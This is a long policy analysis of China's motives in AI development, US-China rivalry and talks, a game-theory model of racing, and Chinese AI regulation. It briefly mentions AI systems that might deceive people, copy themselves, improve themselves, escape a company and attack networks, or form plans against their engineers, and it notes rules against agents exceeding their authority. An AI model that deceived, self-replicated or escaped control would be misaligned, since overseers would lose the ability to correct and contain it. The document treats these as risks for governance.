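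Foreign governments have been friendlier to Chinese AI than foreign publics. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The question was only about regulation, and a person can admire R1 while distrusting the Chinese government. The survey also predates the 2026 Shanghai conference and the new organisation, so it cannot show whether they raised trust in China.

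In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. Ipsos had found a similar gap the year before. Neither company asked whether Chinese AI made people proud of the Party. The high Chinese figure may reflect useful apps, years of favourable news coverage, or caution about what to tell a pollster. The excitement over R1 on social media is more direct evidence of pride, though people who post about a subject usually care about it more than others do.

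### What profit and security would not explain

If China's leaders cared only about profit, they would probably urge companies to keep their best models closed and charge for them. Leaders concerned only with security would hide their best work, and for decades China did follow Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal its strength and bide its time. Celebrating R1 alerted Washington and helped persuade several governments, including those of Australia, Italy and South Korea, to restrict DeepSeek's products.

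Beijing's city authorities also pay for displays of little practical value. In April 2025 they held a half marathon for humanoid robots alongside the human runners. Twenty-one robots started and six finished, the fastest in two hours and 40 minutes. Robot makers got publicity and perhaps some engineering data, but the race was not designed to test robots for factory or military use.

The evidence for prestige as a motive is weaker for large spending. The Big Fund helps pay for chip-making machines that few foreigners will see, and that China needs in case the United States cuts off more supplies. The conferences and training places cost very little by comparison. Prestige therefore seems to explain how and when China shows off its AI better than how much it spends on it.

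The desire for prestige may also affect which goals officials choose. A mayor can more easily win notice for a local laboratory that came first in a ranking than for one that made an existing model more reliable. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that inventors based in China published more than 43,000 groups of related patents on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, more than in the previous decade. China leads by this measure, but the same article quotes an analyst who says the United States has a clear lead in advanced chips, computing infrastructure and the most expensive models.

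### Looking responsible

A government that wants admiration also has to look trustworthy. In Shanghai, Xi called China a "responsible major country" and asked for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI, and he chose to make it before a foreign audience.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a reason in the same collection. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most capable systems as a distant problem for Americans. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, China's claim to lead depends partly on whether foreigners think it takes their concerns seriously. In 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, called for international "red lines" on AI. Lu does not know whether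 Beijing's new tone is opportunistic, and she points out that China still requires little of the companies that build the underlying models. A government seeking prestige can give speeches and set up institutes much more easily than it can impose a safety test that delays a famous company's next release.

A public disaster would be harder to handle with speeches. China's high-speed railway was a source of national pride when two trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people. Workers buried a wrecked carriage at the site, the public suspected a cover-up, and censors tried to restrict reporting. The government also cut train speeds and stopped approving new lines for a time. Officials who had boasted about the railway had reason to hide the accident and to prevent another. Officials who promote AI would have the same reasons after an AI disaster, but they could not limit the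 use of an open-weight model that thousands of foreign companies were already running.

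## Rivalry with the United States and the calls to slow down

Rivalry with the United States strengthens the military and prestige motives most. Military power and prestige depend on comparison, whereas a country benefits from better medicine or cheaper steel whatever its neighbours do, and China's leaders compare themselves mainly with the United States. Rivalry also helps the planners, because American success gives them a target and shows that it is achievable. It makes growth that relies on foreign chips and software look unsafe, since Washington might cut off the supply. It adds least to the case for domestic control, although Chen Yixin's fear of foreign propaganda gives the censors some reason to keep up.

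Rivalry also makes caution harder to defend inside the government. An official who wants to delay a Chinese model has to justify to his superiors letting the Americans have a similar one first.

### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Researchers at China's leading laboratories still thought in September that they were behind "by months or more", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable. These estimates are hard to reconcile exactly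 because each test measures something different and developers can train for the best-known tests. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models.

American officials say part of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s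 Question*. If the Americans are right, Chinese developers will find it easier to narrow the gap than to close it, because distillation depends on the rival's model being stronger.

The gap in chips is larger. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's restrictions.

A lag of a few months matters more if AI begins to speed up AI research, so anyone who expects such a speed-up has reason to fear even a small gap. If two countries' systems both double in capability every six months and one country is six months behind, the leader's systems are always twice as capable. But if AI research tools let the leader double every three months while the follower still takes six, the leader's systems will be eight times as capable as the follower's after a year. These numbers are invented, and a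 follower who can copy the leader would do better.

### Export controls and the suspicion of containment

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, before ChatGPT was public, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. It gave Chinese weapons programmes and human rights abuses as reasons, but not loss of control over AI.

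The controls therefore came before most of the public argument about the dangers of advanced AI. When Americans later cited those dangers as a reason to keep the controls, Chinese officials could easily conclude that this was a new justification for an old policy. In January 2025 the US government also put Zhipu, now called Z.AI abroad, on a trade blacklist.

Donald Trump has relaxed some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he suggested in November 2026 that China might get Blackwells in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Under that policy, American companies would earn money in China while Chinese developers stayed a generation behind.

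Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster was more specific than Xi had been in Shanghai. It said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for a clear distinction between genuine security threats and other concerns. The account does not speak formally for the government, but this position is more useful than a flat refusal, because it accepts safety rules as long as they bind the United States as well as China.

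Chinese suspicion of the controls is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. An American who wants to hold China back may also be right about the risk of losing control of AI.

### A two-player example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why two governments might both race even if both fear disaster. China and the United States each decide whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other loses 4 by falling behind. If both race or both slow down, neither gains a lead. In a catastrophe, each side loses 100. The probability of a catastrophe is p if both race, q if only one does, and zero if neither does.

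If both countries race, each has an expected payoff of −100p. If only one races, its expected payoff is 4 − 100q and the other's is −4 − 100q. If neither races, both payoffs are zero.

| p (both race) | q (one races) | If the other side races: race / slow | If the other side slows: race / slow | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | −3 / −6 | 2 / 0 | Race whatever the other does |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −10 / −12 | −4 / 0 | Do what the other does |
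| 0.10 | 0.05 | −10 / −9 | −1 / 0 | Slow whatever the other does |

With a 3 percent risk, both sides race and each expects to lose 3, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08, the situation is stable whether both race or both slow down. Each side would slow down if it were sure the other would too, so inspections and reliable communication could make a large difference. With 0.10 and 0.05, each side does better by slowing down even if the other races, so neither needs any assurance.

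In the last two cases, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both sides race. If one side slows down alone, the risk falls by two percentage points in one case and five in the other. Against a rival that is racing, a side gains from slowing down only if this lowers the risk by more than four percentage points, because falling behind counts as a loss of 4 and a catastrophe as a loss of 100.

A country that thinks it is behind will think it has little influence on the risk. Suppose the danger is 10 percent if both countries race, 9.5 percent if only the United States does, and 2 percent if only China does. Suppose also that China counts each percentage point of danger as a loss of 1 and falling behind as a loss of 4. Slowing down while the Americans raced would then gain China 0.5 and lose it 4. China would race even if the Americans stopped, because it would gain 4 and expect to lose only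 2. The Americans create most of the danger, so they would do better to slow down even while China raced. This simple version leaves out that if the Americans slowed for long, Chinese companies would reach the frontier and their work would become the more dangerous.

The decision depends on the value of a lead as much as on the risk. If leaders think the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, they may value a lead at 20 or 50 instead of 4, and restraint would have to remove correspondingly more points of risk, though nobody knows the true probabilities.

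A few Chinese engineers told the *Journal* that an existential threat seems distant because the technology is still so young. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their systems are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of assessing how their work will affect society.

### Amodei's essay and the reply

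On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, which The Straits Times called rare. Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

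In the same essay he said that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. From the American side these requests fit together, because a country with a long lead can give up some of it for safety without being overtaken, and chip controls lengthen the lead. For a Chinese official, the same proposal means that everyone slows down and China stays behind.

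The state-run *Global Times* replied the next day that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Chen's essay came out the same day. In it, according to KPBS, Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" when asked about Amodei's essay.

Chinese regulators acknowledged the danger. On the day Guo spoke, the cyberspace regulator published the 2026 update of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Mint, the update described AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, operate in the physical world and deceive. The government was warning its own engineers about deceptive AI while telling foreigners that American warnings were fearmongering. The two positions are consistent if it objected to the remedy, or to who would benefit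 from it.

Trump also rejected the call, partly because of China. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China was happy about. Chinese officials would have found no evidence in these statements that the Americans would slow down. They may also have noticed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

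### Mythos and Z.AI's plan

China's response to an American model earlier in the year had already shown how its officials act when they feel behind. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, can find security flaws in software automatically. A government could respond to such a system by seeking a worldwide limit on it, protecting its own networks, or trying to build one. Mint reported that Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos. Z.AI said in August that it had. If the company's own claim is true, the gap in this field was about four months.

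Officials did not need to believe in AGI to want such a model. An American tool that finds flaws in Chinese power stations and banks is a threat to China. A similar Chinese tool can find the same flaws first so that engineers can repair them, and it can also find flaws in American power stations. The government's fear of this dangerous capability therefore led it to bring the capability to China too.

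Z.AI's plans go further. In July its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, which he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. This research addresses loss of control more than censorship, because engineers who could read a model's reasoning might detect plans to act against them.

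Billions of dollars would be an extraordinary sum for Z.AI, whose revenue is small. The company has raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but its promise to employees doesn't show that it has budgeted the money. Under the plan, it would also work on self-improvement while still learning to understand its models, as the American laboratories are doing.

Even successful safety work can encourage racing. In the two-player example, each side slows down when the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. If researchers halve both, each side does better by racing, and the expected loss from mutual racing rises from zero to 5. Safety research helps most when it removes nearly all the danger, or when governments also agree on a pace.

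### The September agreement

Officials from both countries discussed AI before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent focused on getting it.

Trump and Xi met on 24 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

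The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to his adoption of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The name of the dialogue does not show that either government had endorsed a theory about machines far more capable than people.

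Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel for alerts could be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an act of war. But a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its laboratories could do.

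Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires anyone to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks must not "drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen and after

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Its new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again.

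Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention chips or weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. At the wider summit, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

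Bessent gave a fuller account on American television the next day. He first said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an attack and then let software choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raised the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

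Xi and Biden's Lima statement was narrower and firmer, since it concerned only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments published it. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement did not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and such software could mislead a president who still had the final say.

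| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI; polite interest in Trump's term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in major military operations; guardrails are good | Coordination on safety risks; AI under human control; nothing on military use |

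Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November, repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, so the three governments passed up an easy chance to extend the Lima statement to Russia.

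The two governments' actions match their promises only loosely. China calls for human control and common rules, but it has not offered to slow its laboratories or shown foreigners how it tests their models. The United States set up the dialogue and tightened the chip rules within two months of each other. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), a March 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how the US government told agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, an American company, after it refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chinese officers who read about the dispute would have reason to doubt how committed Washington is to human control.

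Contacts between the two armed forces have grown since the summer, and in a crisis they may matter more than what the presidents say. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time later that month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

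### Whether China is racing to AGI

American arguments for speed usually assume that China is racing to build AGI. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Other Americans doubt that there is such a race. In August 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that China cared more about using existing AI than about building AGI.

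The best evidence for a race comes from the companies. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and a step towards systems that surpass people. Z.AI now has a plan for self-improvement. The state has encouraged such work to some extent. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots, and the Politburo may have meant only this, since it met five months after ChatGPT appeared. William Hannas and other researchers at CSET argue that foreigners who watch only language models overlook Chinese work on other routes to AGI, including robots that learn from the physical world and research inspired by the brain.

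The evidence for the view that China is not racing to build AGI comes mostly from state targets and spending. AI Plus sets targets for the spread of AI but not for reaching AGI, and no published plan gives a date for AGI or puts one body in charge of building it. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about 52 billion dollars) for computing and AI over three years, while Microsoft expected to spend about 80 billion dollars on data centres in one year. However, the lower spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition.

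China's chip purchases are more informative because they involve a trade-off between faster AI progress now and independence from foreign chips later. If Chinese leaders expected AGI to settle the contest within a few years, they would buy every good chip they could get. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. In 2025 Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20. Officials seem willing to accept slower AI progress for the sake of independence, which suggests that they expect a long competition.

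The weak orders may have other causes. Companies may dislike the terms, and some were renting better chips abroad, which is why Washington wrote the November rule. Bessent also wants Americans to believe that his government's policy is working. Even so, state pressure against foreign chips and targets for wide use of AI are together hard to reconcile with a crash programme for AGI. They fit a leadership that wants useful AI everywhere and its own supply of chips, and lets ambitious companies pursue AGI as fast as those priorities allow.

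Such a leadership might welcome a worldwide slowdown at the frontier, since it would give Chinese chip-makers time to catch up and have very little effect on AI Plus. But what counts as good enough in cyber operations and war depends on what the Americans have, as Mythos showed, and the slowdown Amodei proposed came with a ban on chips. A better test of whether China is racing to AGI would be an American offer to slow down under inspection and to relax the chip controls in return. Washington has not made that offer, but if it did and China refused, the case that China is racing would be much stronger.

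## When the Party has put control before speed

China's leaders might also slow AI development on their own, without an American offer. A party that guards its monopoly on power has more reason than most governments to stop a technology it cannot control. Since 2020, the Party's leaders have several times accepted lost wealth or delayed products to keep control of private companies, public speech and personal data. They have taken far fewer binding measures to prevent people from losing control of AI.

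### Why a controlling party might hold AI back

The leaders of a Leninist party may lose their property and freedom if it loses power, whereas elected politicians who mishandle AI risk only losing the next election. The Party's leaders should therefore be more careful about anything that could bring it down. The Party also tolerates no independent centre of organised power, which is why it supervises churches, trade unions and rich businessmen. An AI system with its own aims would be such a centre, and so would a company that alone knew how to direct one. If the Party's leaders became alarmed, no court or opposition party could stop them from closing an AI laboratory.

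The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), an Australian commentary, argues that the Party's instincts for overregulation, conformity and caution could frustrate its ambitions in AI, and calls the obsession with security "a straitjacket it chooses to wear". It expected AI development to collide with censorship. DeepSeek released R1 within a year, so censorship had evidently hindered Chinese developers less than the commentary expected. Some developers were already good at complying. The commentary mentions that researchers at Fudan University ranked Chinese models by how ideologically correct their answers were and put ByteDance's Doubao-Pro first.

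Many Chinese experts think that stopping AI development would make China less secure, whereas the argument for restraint also assumes that leaders would feel safer after stopping. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes the title of an article by Zhang Linghan, a prominent law professor: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

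### The crackdown on internet companies

On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators halted it ten days later, two days before trading was due to start. They had financial reasons, since Ant arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people and left nearly all the risk with banks. The timing suggests that they also wanted to assert their authority over Ma.

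In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars. In July the Cyberspace Administration began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York, and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Officials feared that data about Chinese passengers and roads might reach the American government. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

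Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars of market value, by widely quoted estimates, though the pandemic and rising American interest rates explain part of the loss. Leaders thought they could afford it because the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021 and, Singer and Sheehan add, many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

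Party leaders began to relent when growth fell sharply. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support the internet companies, and Didi's app returned in January 2023. A last large fine on Ant that July largely ended the campaign. But the leadership kept some of the power it had gained. State bodies kept the board seats they had acquired in some companies, and the tutoring ban is still in force, although officials now apply it less strictly.

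The campaign is good evidence that the Party will accept very large losses to discipline private business. It is weaker evidence of how the Party would treat advanced AI, because officials could see whom they were stopping and understood Ant's and Didi's businesses, without having to judge what an unfamiliar machine might do.

China's first rules for algorithms took effect in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration required companies to register the algorithms that recommend news and videos and to let users turn the recommendations off. Companies also had to "actively transmit positive energy", a requirement Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. By then officials had a register of algorithms and some experience of questioning the people who built them.

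### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT's public release. Officials feared a product that could give forbidden answers to millions of people. The draft met unusual resistance. Scholars held meetings and published amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

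| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
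| Users' identity | Providers must check real names | No such clause, though other laws require checks |
| Forbidden answers | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop the answers, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No amounts; other laws decide |
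| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values and must not incite subversion | The same |

Regulators mostly dropped demands that no developer could have met. A language model produces likely text, and its makers cannot guarantee that every answer is true or that all its training data is objective. Regulators kept the political limits, which companies could meet well enough with filters and training. The exemption for research was a larger concession, because it let laboratories build and use models without asking the censors first.

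The National Development and Reform Commission, which wants AI to raise growth, signed the final text second, after the Cyberspace Administration. Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign of the commission's rising influence, since the order of signatures reflects rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

### Testing chatbots before release

Companies must assess and register public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most chatbots. In February 2024 the standards committee that later wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework explained how to do the assessment, which requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets.

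The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. On another 300 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and culture, it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

A model that only just passes the first test answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. At that rate, if users sent it a million such questions a day, it would answer about 50,000. Singer and Sheehan suggest officials may have relaxed about such failures because a chatbot answers one person at a time, whereas a forbidden post can spread to millions. A 5 percent failure rate would be far too high for a system that might copy itself onto other computers, because one failure could be enough.

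In its document, the committee does ask companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for people misusing AI to make biological weapons. It sets no pass mark for either danger.

Registration delayed some products. Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. The number of services registered then rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan interpret the increase as a sign of growing official confidence that developers can control their models' output, though more companies were also applying.

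In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration's Shanghai office announced penalties for three companies that had resumed services officials had ordered offline. Geopolitechs calls it the first publicly disclosed case of its kind. In the wider campaign, inspectors found faults including a voice cloned without its owner's consent, pornographic images and instructions for exposing people's private information.

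### The AI law that keeps being postponed

The State Council listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing in 2023 and 2024. It dropped the bill from its 2025 plan and promised more vaguely to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan denied that this was a retreat. She argued, according to Geopolitechs, that the state wanted several coordinated laws on data, algorithms and particular uses, and that other bills had passed after being dropped from the plan. Singer and Sheehan link the earlier delay to the effort to catch up with American companies.

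A group of scholars and a group of legislators each offered a version of an AI law, neither of which was a government bill. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates the scholars' version, which names the promotion of innovation as its first purpose and mentions national security later. In 2025 Quan Heng, a legislator from Shanghai, and several colleagues proposed banning some uses of AI and regulating the rest according to risk, much as the European Union does.

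In 2026 officials promised faster work on AI legislation. The legislature's annual report in March offered only further research, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May the State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that none of the 14 bills due to go to the legislature that year was an AI law. Caixin reported that on 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. Three days later the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and activities in Antarctica, but none on AI (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

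China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include AI, effective January 2026. A draft described in Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) included support for AI research, algorithms and infrastructure, along with better ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks. These aims are broad and give laboratories little guidance on what they may build.

Even without the law, ministries can issue binding rules within months. But since 2021 the State Council has generally limited the fines in such rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where someone's life, health or financial security has suffered. A law could set penalties high enough to matter to a large company.

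### AI companions and AI agents

In August 2025 the AI Plus programme encouraged companionship apps. Four months later the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules to restrict them. The Administration and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in its summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), that the authorities were worried about emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

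Companies may no longer offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must remind users how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies also may not "excessively" please users in ways that make users dependent. The usual bans on subversion and separatism apply too.

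Providers have to submit a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, less than 0.1 percent of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, so the power to suspend a service matters much more. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like agents that users had customised.

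The government has not reversed these rules, but it seems to have narrowed them before they took effect. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor technology site, reports that the December draft also covered customer-service bots and productivity tools. The final text excludes them, along with education and scientific research. Officials therefore restricted a product that worried them without hindering the business uses their adoption targets depend on.

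Regulators have been gentler with AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes guidelines that three agencies issued in May, which call for safety and promote 19 uses. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan to give agents digital identities to make their actions traceable. Although the City News Service headline calls them regulations, these are guidelines, and other officials still have to write many of the detailed requirements. The guidelines also repeat the AI Plus adoption target for 2027.

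The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China News Service reported in November that the industry ministry would also tighten network-access checks on devices that run agents.

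Companies have also signed voluntary pacts. In July, Baidu and others signed one on agents and personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). In November, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations promised risk assessments, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking data or running out of control (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*, 2026).

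### Does confidence bring regulation?

Singer and Sheehan offer the best-known explanation of when Beijing tightens and loosens control over technology. They argue that leaders use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. Leaders also regulate more readily when the economy is doing well, because it can better withstand any slowdown that regulation causes.

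| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growing by about 6.5% a year | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Strong rebound in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Looser |
| From early 2025 | Confident again, after R1 | Weak | Unclear |

The account fits the softening of the 2023 rules well, but with only four periods it is hard to separate the effect of growth from that of confidence in technology. In the first period, regulation was light although growth was steady, which suggests that confidence matters more. But the Politburo began to ease its pressure on internet companies in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, which points to growth. The strict draft of April 2023 also fits the confidence explanation poorly, because it appeared when China felt behind, although regulators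 soon softened it.

Since the paper appeared in July 2025, Chinese models have come close to the best American ones and the economy has stayed weak. According to the paper, this combination would make Beijing less predictable, so almost any outcome would fit its account. It already cited signs of tighter control, including reports that officials in Zhejiang were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff had surrendered their passports. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says that enforcement intensified in 2026. New rules on ethical review and the restrictions on AI companions also support the idea that Beijing tightens control when it is confident.

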